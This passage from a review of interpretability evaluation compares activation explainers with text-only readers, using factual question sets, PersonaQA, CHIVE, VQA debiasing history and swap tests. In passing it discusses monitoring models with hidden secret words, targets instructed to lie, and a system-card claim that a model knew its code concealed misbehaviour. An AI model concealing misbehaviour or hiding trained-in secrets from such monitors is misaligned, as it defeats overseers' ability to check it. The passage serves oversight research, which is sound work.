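Li and colleagues ran the text baseline on six sets of factual questions that earlier work had used to evaluate explainers. Each item links a subject to an answer through a relation, as currency links the United States to the dollar. The target read a text that mentioned the subject, and the explainer got the target's activations and the question. The reader, which had no extra training, got the original text followed by the question. All three started from the same model, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Ministral-8B-Instruct. Answers were limited to 20 tokens and counted as correct if they contained the right word.

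The table compares the reader with an explainer trained on LatentQA. The explainer's scores are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15.

| Question | Llama: explainer | Llama: text only | Ministral: explainer | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
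| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.64** | **0.61** | **0.68** |

Patchscopes, which uses an untrained explainer, averaged only 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral, even though its scoring rule was easier. Li and colleagues inserted the activation at each layer of the explainer in turn and gave credit if any of the outputs contained the answer.

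The results vary by topic. On Llama, the LatentQA explainer was significantly better than the reader on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on foods. On Ministral, most of the reader's lead comes from constellations, and without them the averages are 0.66 and 0.68. The explainer may have done better on athletes because the activations contributed something, or because of the 20-token limit. An ordinary model often begins with a full sentence and may reach the limit before it gives the answer, whereas LatentQA training teaches an explainer to answer briefly.

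These explainers must have taken the name of the country or athlete from the activations, but as in the LeBron James example, they could supply the rest themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that such questions can only test whether information about the input is lost on the way to the activation, not what information the target itself has learned about the subject. They therefore went on to build PersonaQA, a set of questions about invented people.

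Li and colleagues then tested directly whether an explainer could succeed through text inversion. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages of web text to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. They ran this model on the six question sets, which it had not been trained on, and gave the reconstructed text to both the ordinary Llama and a Llama trained on the LatentQA questions with text in place of activations.

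With activations from every token, the ordinary Llama averaged 0.64 on the rebuilt text, the same as on the original. The LatentQA explainer, restricted to layer 15 for a fairer comparison, averaged 0.61. In Li and colleagues' table, the explainer scored higher than inversion on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76), although they write that inversion always does better under these conditions. The text-trained Llama averaged 0.54, mainly because it named the right sport for 39% of the athletes, compared with 76% for the ordinary Llama. Training a reader on the explainer's task can make it worse at the test questions, so an untrained reader is worth running too.

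A single activation holds less of the text. The ordinary Llama averaged about 0.3 when it used text that the better of two rebuilding models had produced from one activation per item. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 under its generous scoring rule, but only about 0.1 when Li and colleagues used one source layer and one insertion layer.

The inversion experiment shows that enough text can be recovered from layer-15 activations to answer most of these questions. A different model recovered the text, so the experiment doesn't show that an explainer works this way. But because an explainer might be rebuilding the text, a high score on these questions is uninformative for evaluating it.

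### Filtering out the cases that a reader can solve

Researchers can also use a text reader to filter a test set. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems with Qwen3-32B and used a language model to flag 2,300 points where the target backtracked or changed its approach. They chose points where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. At one of these points, the target had just written that the final result should be −4006, then continued, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again."

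At each point, they asked the explainer whether the target was missing information, uncertain or considering alternatives, and if so, about what. About 230 answers (10%) were both correct and specific. They then asked a language model the same questions, giving it only the preceding text, and removed the cases that this model got right. Roughly 100 remained, which they report as about 5% of the total.

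Two other readers were given less text. One had only the probed tokens and got 0 of 181 cases right. The other also had the arithmetic problem from the user's prompt, but none of the target's reasoning, and got 51 right. Anyone who had run only the first baseline would have concluded that the text could not explain any of the explainer's success.

The 5% figure could be too low or too high. The filter removes a case whenever the reader succeeds, even if the explainer took the reason from the activation. It also keeps cases in which the explainer made a lucky guess. Arithmetic offers only a few plausible reasons to stop and check, so some lucky guesses are likely among 2,300 attempts. A stronger reader, or several attempts by the same one, would remove more cases. It would therefore help to report which model did the filtering, how many attempts it had, and how many cases survive when the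 explainer gets activations from an unrelated problem.

The strictest comparison is with a model trained on the explainer's own task but given only text. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project, replacing the activations with all the text up to the probed point. They reasoned that, because the explainer starts as a copy of the target, a text-trained copy would compute much the same activations while reading. It performed similarly to the explainer. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures, and write that they are too uncertain about the run to present it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, a model that has only the text could do much of what an Activation Oracle can do.

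### Asking a different model

A reader copied from the target shares the target's knowledge and habits. When it gives the same answer as the explainer, that answer may be one any model would give after reading the text, or it may be specific to this target. Using a model from another family as the reader can help distinguish the two cases. This method comes from research on introspection, which tests whether language models can report facts about themselves that an outsider could not work out.

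Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own responses without writing out any reasoning. For example, it had to predict the second character of the answer it would give to a prompt. They then trained GPT-4o on the same questions about Llama, with the same number of examples. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

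The second model's score estimates how much of the target's behaviour an outsider can predict from the prompt and from examples of the target's habits. Sometimes the outsider predicts as well as the target does. Binder and colleagues also trained Llama to predict whether hints or follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against a 50% baseline, and GPT-4o, trained on the same data, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's score therefore does not by itself show that it had learned something about itself.

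*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to tasks closer to those of explainers. In one, a model reads a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A" and predicts whether, and how, Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Neither received any activations, so the gap shows how much better a text-only baseline can do when the model making the predictions is a copy of the target. In a second task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations on one sentence ("Paris is the capital of") with those from another ("Rome is the capital of"). The models received the inserted activation and predicted its effect on the output. Qwen3-8B scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%.

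Researchers disagree about whether such gaps show self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict other models better when the two are more similar. A model is most similar to itself, and Song and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. Some results from Li, Guo and colleagues fit the objection. When they trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100. Two similar models, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

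*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a model's written explanation of its own answer and one from a model of another family that gave the same answer, and tests how well each helps a third model predict the first model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more in every family. Matching the answers matters because an explanation could otherwise help simply by revealing which answer the first model gave.

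To apply the method to an explainer, a researcher can give the full text to several models from other families and ask each what the target is doing or will do next. If examples of the target's behaviour are available, the models should train on them first, as GPT-4o did. The researcher can then compare how often the explainer is right on questions that most of the other models get wrong with how often it is wrong on questions that they get right. Because of the similarity objection, the panel should also include a close relative of the target. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the explainer respond differently. If the explainer's answers move towards the target's once it receives the activations, it is probably reading them.

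### Testing whether a tool improves predictions

In practice, someone investigating a model has both the transcript and the tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tool helps at all when the transcript is also available. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause.

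For example, a user's script contained a function named randomNum with parameters max and min. When Gemma-3-27B explained the script, it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the pipeline renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the error in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

For each prompt, the target writes 30 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in them and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. An agent then tries roughly 10 to 15 edits of the prompt, collecting 30 new responses each time, and another model answers the question for every response. This produces claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen, Ong and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave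 out cases in between. The labels come from rerunning the target, so nobody has to know the true cause in advance.

They also balanced true and false claims, so always giving the same answer can't beat chance. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a later dataset from the same pipeline, in which a model has to predict how often the behaviour occurs after an edit. The answers in that dataset are much less balanced, with 1,608 at 0% and 328 at 100%.

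In the main test, a predictor model reads the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In other runs, it can also query a tool up to five times. The tools are an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features. The predictor can't edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would be running the experiment. The table gives the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

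| Predictor | Transcript only | With Activation Oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B was the target or when the predictor could make more queries. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this did not improve the results.

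With Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the tools did change the verdict on 8 to 16% of claims, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%.

In one of the mistakes, a user made a request about Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had identified that setting as the only place the name appeared.

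The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. Of 479 true claims, only 3 had a description stating that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker hints in favour of the claim appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints alone gave a score of 0.60, so they carried some information. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by just 0.001, which means the predictor could already get nearly all of this information from the transcript.

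The same claims allow a comparison with a second model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, with 23,944 examples in each case. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did. This conflicts with Li, Guo and colleagues' result on hints, which used the same two models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or that both models need more data before such an advantage could appear on behaviour this varied.

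Some researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether models could guess such explanations from a description alone, using four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of some behaviour. For each case, they described the behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for their five best guesses. In one case, a model had replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Claude Opus 4.1 included this cause in its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so 6 times out of 10. In the other three cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 8 times out of 10. But the researchers already knew the causes when they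 wrote the descriptions, and their wording may have made the guesses easier.

CHIVE covers only behaviour whose cause a careful reader can find in the prompt. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools helped uncover behaviour that researchers had trained into a model and that the prompt did not reveal. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think the tools helped there because such training leaves unusual content in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the text. The best possible score on CHIVE is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

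### What an explainer can show when it only matches a reader

Bauer and colleagues argue that an explainer would remain useful even if a text-trained reader matched it on every task. The reader can infer what follows from a text, but not whether a specific activation contains that information. Finding the layer at which a model's answer is settled, for example, requires a tool that reads the activations layer by layer. But they accept that such an explainer would be no better than the reader for monitoring what a model is doing.

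Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measure what activations contain by giving a judge model a natural language autoencoder's description of one activation, without the source text. With descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders, the judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. A reader with the source text might do as well, but the result shows that the description, which the autoencoder produced from a single activation, contained the information needed to identify the continuation.

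A description could also help just by revealing the topic. Lek and colleagues therefore compare it with the description of a closely related text that has a different answer. For the question of who lent the book, for example, the two texts could be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of the autoencoders' main training, the judge gave the right answer about two to three times as much probability with the matching description as with the other one. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between three and eleven.

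Explainers can also detect differences between targets that the text does not show. Jakkli and colleagues added a small vector representing pirates to the target's activations while it answered a question about its day. The reply was nearly identical to the usual one, and a language model that read it detected no change. But the explainer described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". Adding a vector v changes the activation from f(x) to roughly f(x) + v, so the text no longer determines it. The CHIVE results suggest that explainers may be less sensitive to states that arise without such an intervention.

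Anthropic uses activation-reading tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, to support claims such as that a model knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. In a blog post about the CHIVE work, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues acknowledge that most of the case studies in these system cards include no comparison with a transcript reader, so readers generally cannot tell how much of the evidence came from the tool. They suggest stating which findings are visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool. They would treat claims about what caused a behaviour as at most suggestive when the only evidence comes from these tools.

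## Building test sets on which the usual answer is wrong

Baselines measure how well guessing does on an existing test set. VQA researchers also built new test sets on which guessing fails. One design pairs each question with two images that require different answers. In another, answers that are common in training are rare in the test set. Researchers can adapt both designs to explainers, but they can also game them, as happened in VQA.

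### Two similar images for each question

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that, in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is the right answer to 39% of those that begin "How many". They also report that a system that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87% on those questions.

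Balancing "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not solve this. A system could still learn that the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and that the answer to those beginning "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time. The answer to each question has to vary, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second image for each one.

For each question, a crowd worker looked at the 24 images most similar to the original, as measured by the activations of an image-recognition network, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new image had to show a woman. Ten other workers answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became its label. The two images form a complementary pair. They have different correct answers to the same question, so a system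 that sees only the question must get at least one of them wrong.

For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24, sometimes because the object was too small or the alternative was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. The method therefore misses some of the strongest priors. For about 9% of the questions, the ten workers' most common answer was still the original one. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images, almost twice as many as the original.

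Goyal and colleagues tested four systems on it. The table gives their accuracy in percent. HieCoAtt and MCB give more weight to some image regions than to others, and MCB had won the 2016 VQA competition.

| System | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced data | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Standard network | 54.4 | 47.6 | 51.6 |
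| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

Systems trained on the original data lost 6 to 7 points on the balanced test, and the systems that used images lost almost as much as the one that didn't. On yes-or-no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. Part of the loss may be because the new images are harder, since they closely resemble images with a different answer.

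Scoring whole pairs reveals more than average accuracy does. HieCoAtt, trained on the original data, scored 50.3% on individual items but answered both items correctly in only 13.5% of pairs. In 59.9% of pairs, it gave the same answer for both images. After training on balanced data, it answered both items correctly in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer for both images in 49.4%.

A simple case shows why the two scores differ so much. Suppose every pair has one "yes" and one "no". A system uses the image in a share r of the pairs and gets both items right, and in the rest it gives the same answer twice, so it gets one item right. Then

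item accuracy = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

pair accuracy = r

An item accuracy of 60% can correspond to a pair accuracy of only 20%. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50% on items and zero on pairs. Flipping a coin for each item scores 50% on items and 25% on pairs, so pair accuracy also needs to be compared with random guessing.

### Changing which answers are common

Training and test questions in VQA v2 still have similar answer frequencies, so a system can benefit from learning them. Always giving the most common training answer for each type of question scores 32.1% on VQA v2, not much below the 35.1% it scores on the original dataset. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this benefit by dividing the existing questions differently between training and test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". It is a counterfactual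 split, meaning a test set on which the usual training answer is often wrong.

The procedure pools the labelled questions and groups them by opening words and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if one answer is "black". Each group goes entirely to training or entirely to the test set. The procedure goes through the groups in turn and puts each one in the test set unless it is already in training. After each step, it finds the unassigned group that covers the most words that are in the test set but not in training, and puts that group in training. Once the test set holds about a third of the data, all remaining groups go to training.

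In the version built from VQA v2, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training questions, but the usual answer to a type of question can differ between the two sets. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
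| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Standard network | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 |

Every system lost more than 20 points, and the standard network fell almost to the level of the question-only system. MCB's accuracy on yes-or-no questions dropped from 77.9% to 41.0%. Failing to read the image would only lower accuracy to about 50%, so the lower score indicates that MCB was applying a rule from training that no longer held. The order of the systems also changed. Stacked Attention Networks did slightly better than Neural Module Networks on VQA v2 but worse on VQA-CP. The first row would be zero on VQA-CP if annotators always agreed with each other.

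Agrawal and colleagues also designed GVQA (the G is for "grounded"), a system for this test. A question indicates both what to look for and what kind of answer to give. An ordinary network can mix these up and learn that plates are white, so GVQA handles them separately. One component receives the image and the question without its opening words, finds the relevant region and lists what it recognises there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another component receives only the question and predicts the kind of answer, such as a colour. The system then returns the item on the list that is a colour, "black". For a yes-or-no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", it takes "shorts" from the question and checks whether the image component recognised any.

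GVQA builds on Stacked Attention Networks and raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 25.0% to 31.3%. Almost all of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 58.0%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, it rose only from 21.7% to 22.1%. On the ordinary VQA v2 split, GVQA scored 48.2%, compared with 52.0% for Stacked Attention Networks. Some loss is expected there because the prior is useful when test questions resemble training questions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future systems could fall back on the prior when they are unsure what the image shows.

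VQA-CP defines the usual answer by the question's opening words alone. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) introduces GQA-OOD, a benchmark that defines it within groups of questions that share a context, such as questions about objects on walls. Context matters because "red" is the usual answer for a rose but a rare one for a violet. Within each group, the benchmark separates the common answers (the "head") from the rare ones (the "tail"). According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), it uses the groups with the most unevenly distributed answers and adds three metrics. When head and tail are scored separately, a system that relies on the prior will do well on the head and badly on the tail, while one that has merely learned to avoid common answers will do the opposite.

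### Scoring well by avoiding the common answer

VQA-CP became the standard test for debiasing methods, which are meant to make a system rely less on the question prior. But *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that most of these methods, deliberately or accidentally, exploited how the test was built. Each group of questions goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so a type of yes-or-no question with mostly "no" answers in training will have mostly "yes" answers in the test. A method can score well just by avoiding the common training answer.

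To show how far this goes, Teney and colleagues built a system that ignores the image and uses only the question's type t. It counts how often each answer a occurs with that type in training, N(a, t), and picks an answer at random with probability

p(a | t) ∝ 1 / N(a, t)

so that the rarest training answers become the most likely. (It leaves out answers below a minimum count, which would otherwise get enormous probabilities.) This system scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on number questions, higher than any of the published methods in their comparison. On the remaining questions it scored almost zero, because too many answers are possible. Its overall accuracy was still 31.8%, slightly above GVQA's.

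They also took an ordinary trained network and blocked its preferred answer to every question. On yes-or-no questions in the test, this raised accuracy from 43.0% to 82.4% without making the network any better at using images. On questions held out from the training data, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 44.1%.

Many researchers also tuned their methods on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. Teney and colleagues show the effect with a simple debiasing method that pairs questions with random images and penalises the network for giving the right answer a high score. When they chose the strength of the penalty by overall test accuracy, the network reached 55.4%, compared with 38.8% without the penalty and 52.0% for the best published method they list. But it gained only 0.3 points on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. A weaker penalty gained 2.0 points on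 those questions, but its overall accuracy would have been below that of the best published method.

The usual check, training a second copy of the system on VQA v2 and reporting its accuracy, did not reveal the damage. With the strong penalty, the second copy scored only 2.7 points below a network without the penalty, while the copy trained on VQA-CP scored 10.5 points below on held-out questions from its own training data. The drop is smaller on VQA v2 because its answers are more balanced, so the common answers that the network learns to avoid are less dominant.

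Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on ordinary and shifted data, with 8,000 training questions held out to measure ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on the held-out questions can't predict accuracy on the shifted test, but some researchers found these questions good enough for tuning. Questions with many possible answers deserve the most attention, because guesses are rarely right. Small gains should be averaged over several runs. Teney and colleagues also recommend that new benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of shift, so that no single trick works on all of them.

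### Pairs and shifted answers for explainers

For an explainer, a complementary pair consists of one question and two activations with different right answers. The source of the activations determines which shortcuts the pair rules out. If they come from an angry letter and a calm one, the question "Is the writer angry?" is no longer enough, but text inversion still works. If they come from two Taboo targets that read the same prompt, one with the secret word "moon" and one with "cloud", the text doesn't help either. An explainer that gets both words right must have used something specific to each target. (Researchers can also edit activations directly while the text stays the same.)

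As with images, the two sources should differ as little as possible except in the answer. In the earlier lie-detection example, recovering the instruction to lie was enough to answer correctly. A better pair would be two conversations that both contain the instruction, one in which the target lies and one in which it tells the truth anyway.

Researchers who train their own explainer can also copy VQA-CP by grouping questions by wording and answer, then holding some groups out of training for the test. For example, "How will the assistant speak?" could appear in training with every answer except "Like a pirate". If the explainer is already trained, researchers can use the GQA-OOD approach instead. They estimate the explainer's question prior with activations from random text, then score the items whose right answer is likely under that prior separately from the rest. A large gap between the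 two scores suggests that the explainer relies on the prior.

The warning about tuning applies here too, because an explainer's score can depend heavily on the layer and tokens the activations come from and on the wording of the question. Karvonen and colleagues tested an explainer trained only on LatentQA questions on the Taboo models. It named 4.4% of the secret words when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given the activation of a single well-chosen token. Trying several tokens on the test set and reporting the best score would inflate the result. To avoid this when choosing between two wordings of the question, they used separate validation prompts. They also note that in a real audit nobody has the labels needed to tune such choices.

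Some scoring rules do this kind of tuning automatically. Patchscopes gets credit if the output from any insertion layer is right, so its score reflects the best layer for each item, chosen with knowledge of the answer. Scores can also change when the same evaluation is repeated. When Li and colleagues ran their Patchscopes evaluation in sequence instead of spreading it over several processors, its average on their six factual question sets rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

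### Testing facts that only the target has learned

To stop the explainer answering from general knowledge, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA from invented facts. They made up 72 people, gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. They fine-tuned only the target on these texts. At test time, the target received only "My name is" and the person's name, and the explainer had to supply the six facts.

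PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so "Mohammad Aziz" is from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the same facts belong to different people, so he might be from France and prefer skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and facts are made up, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. The shuffled version is a counterfactual split for the explainer's own knowledge, since the answer the explainer would guess from a name is usually wrong.

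The table shows accuracy in percent with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Fantasy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The LatentQA explainer named the right country for 72% of people in the original version and 3% in the shuffled version. With Ministral-8B, accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. A Ministral reader with only the text scored 3% on countries in the original version, so comparing the explainer only with this baseline would have made it look excellent. The reader scored so low mainly because it often refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on small talk.

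Li and colleagues then re-marked the explainer's answers about the Llama target trained on shuffled facts, this time against the original facts, which this target had never learned. Average accuracy rose from 3.5% to 40.2%, and accuracy for countries rose from 3% to 94%. The explainer had evidently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the rest. This comparison takes almost no extra work, because it only requires marking the same answers twice.

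Patchscopes seemed to do better on shuffled facts, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games. Li and colleagues then gave an ordinary Llama no activations but as many attempts per question as Patchscopes has layers, and counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. It scored 19% on both, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success can come from guessing many times from a short list of popular answers.

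The zeros on the invented version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts reasonably well, recalling between 50% (board games) and 92% (music genres) of them when prompted directly. But to report "Zephyrball", an explainer has to write a word it has never seen, and it might fail at that even if it could read a familiar sport from the same activation. The target's activations also may not contain a person's favourite sport yet if it has read only that person's name.

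Li and colleagues also tested an explainer that had learned facts the target had not. They made a new set of 200 invented people with at most ten possible values for each kind of fact, and trained an explainer on texts about 160 of them before training it to read activations. When the target had learned about all 200 people, the explainer averaged 24% on the 40 left out of its texts. When they replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had learned about none of them, the explainer averaged 27%, so it was attributing facts to a target that had never learned them.

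They argue that a faithful explainer would have scored zero with the ordinary Llama. That is slightly too strict, because a random guess among ten equally common values would be right 10% of the time. The comparison between 24% and 27% is also rough, since the explainer had trained on the people in the later test. But 27% is well above what guessing should give, and the difference probably comes from the explainer's own training.

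### Better scores from Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more favourable result with Activation Oracles. The original PersonaQA data is not public, so they made their own shuffled version with 100 people and 50,000 texts. They trained their explainers on activations from the original models, and never on the fine-tuned targets or the facts about these people. An untrained explainer gave the right answer about 5% of the time. Activation Oracles for the three openly available models scored about 14%, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%.

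These scores suggest that the explainers read some facts that were neither in the text nor in their own training. Shuffling removes any clue a name gives to the answer, but it leaves the overall frequency of each answer unchanged. If football is the favourite sport of 20 of the 100 people, always answering "football" scores 20% on sports. The 14% should therefore be compared with the score from always giving the most common value for each kind of fact.

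The reason for Claude's higher score is unclear. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have stored the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its explainer may have mattered. For example, they updated all of that explainer's weights, but trained only a small set of added weights for the others. Wider training data helped the other explainers, but Claude's did about as well with even the narrowest data.

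Nobody knows the best possible score. It is often estimated by training a probe to predict the fact from the activation, but many answers in this dataset belong to only three to five people, too few to train a probe on. On the 200-person set from Li and colleagues, a probe averaged 25%, about the same as their explainer. The targets' accuracy also depended on how the question was asked. They correctly answered more than 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama and Qwen, the explainer did better on the yes-or-no questions than the target did.

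A score of 14% could therefore mean that the explainer missed most of the information in the activations, or that the activations held little information and the explainer found most of it. To know which, researchers need to establish what the target learned and whether its activations contain it.

### A recipe for building such a test

The following steps combine what worked in these experiments with fixes for what went wrong.

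1. Choose kinds of fact with a short list of familiar values, such as ten well-known sports, and use each value equally often. Random guessing then scores exactly 10%, and 200 people give 20 examples per value, which makes a probe more practical. Familiar words also avoid the spelling problem of the invented version. Instead of inventing facts, Li and colleagues suggest using a target whose training data is more recent than the explainer's, and asking about what happened in between.

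2. Assign the values without regard to the names, and fine-tune at least two targets with different assignments. Maria Silva might prefer cricket in one target and hockey in the other. The same name, text and question then have two right answers, which makes a complementary pair. With k values and k targets, each person can have every value exactly once, and any explainer that ignores the difference between targets will score exactly 1/k. Two targets are usually more affordable, since each Llama target for PersonaQA took Li and colleagues about 96 GPU hours.

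3. Write many different texts about each person, and mix in ordinary conversations. Both PersonaQA datasets use 500 texts per person. For the Taboo models, 90% of the training data was general chat, because narrow training can leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read. Keep all of these texts out of the explainer's training.

4. Check that the target learned each fact, with open questions, yes-or-no questions and wordings that did not occur in training. Keep only the facts it gets right in every format and that the original model gets wrong. In the 200-person set, the target recalled 97% of favourite sports but only 20% of countries, so a low score on countries there is no evidence against an explainer.

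5. Check that the activations contain the fact. Train a probe on the same layer and tokens that the explainer will receive, and test it on people it hasn't seen. A good score shows that the fact is available, but a poor one doesn't show that it is absent. It may also help to use a prompt that requires the fact, such as a request to suggest a birthday present for Maria Silva, and to take the activations just before the reply. If the suggestion fits her favourite sport, the target probably used the fact.

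6. Ask the explainer the same questions with activations from the original model, which has never learned the facts. Its score should fall to the level of guessing. If the score stays higher, the explainer is getting answers from somewhere other than the target.

7. Set aside some people, and if possible a whole target, for choosing the layer, the tokens and the wording. Then run the final test once on the rest. Report pair accuracy as well as item accuracy, and give separate scores for answers that the explainer's question prior favours and those it doesn't.

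## Changing the activations while the question stays the same

In a complementary pair, the researcher asks one question about two activations. The swap test does the same with any question the explainer has already answered. The researcher replaces the activation with one from another source, called the donor, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The answer should then change to the correct one for the donor.

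Changing the activations while keeping the question fixed is the most direct check on whether an explainer uses them. The check compares p(a | q, h) with p(a | q, h′), where h′ is the donor activation. The two are equal if the explainer ignores activations. A blind run makes a similar comparison, but its input is often unlike anything in the explainer's training. A donor is an ordinary activation, so an odd answer can't be due to a missing input.

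### How to run a swap

1. Choose a question with a known right answer for the original activation. With a Taboo target, this could be "What is the secret word?", where the answer is "moon".

2. Choose a donor for which the same question has a different right answer, also known in advance, such as an activation from a target whose word is "cloud".

3. Put the donor at the same placeholders. It should come from the same layer and cover the same number of tokens. The prompts that Karvonen and colleagues use state the layer number and contain one placeholder per activation, so a mismatch in either would change the visible text as well.

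4. Record whether the answer becomes "cloud", stays at "moon" or turns into something else, and note the probability of both words.

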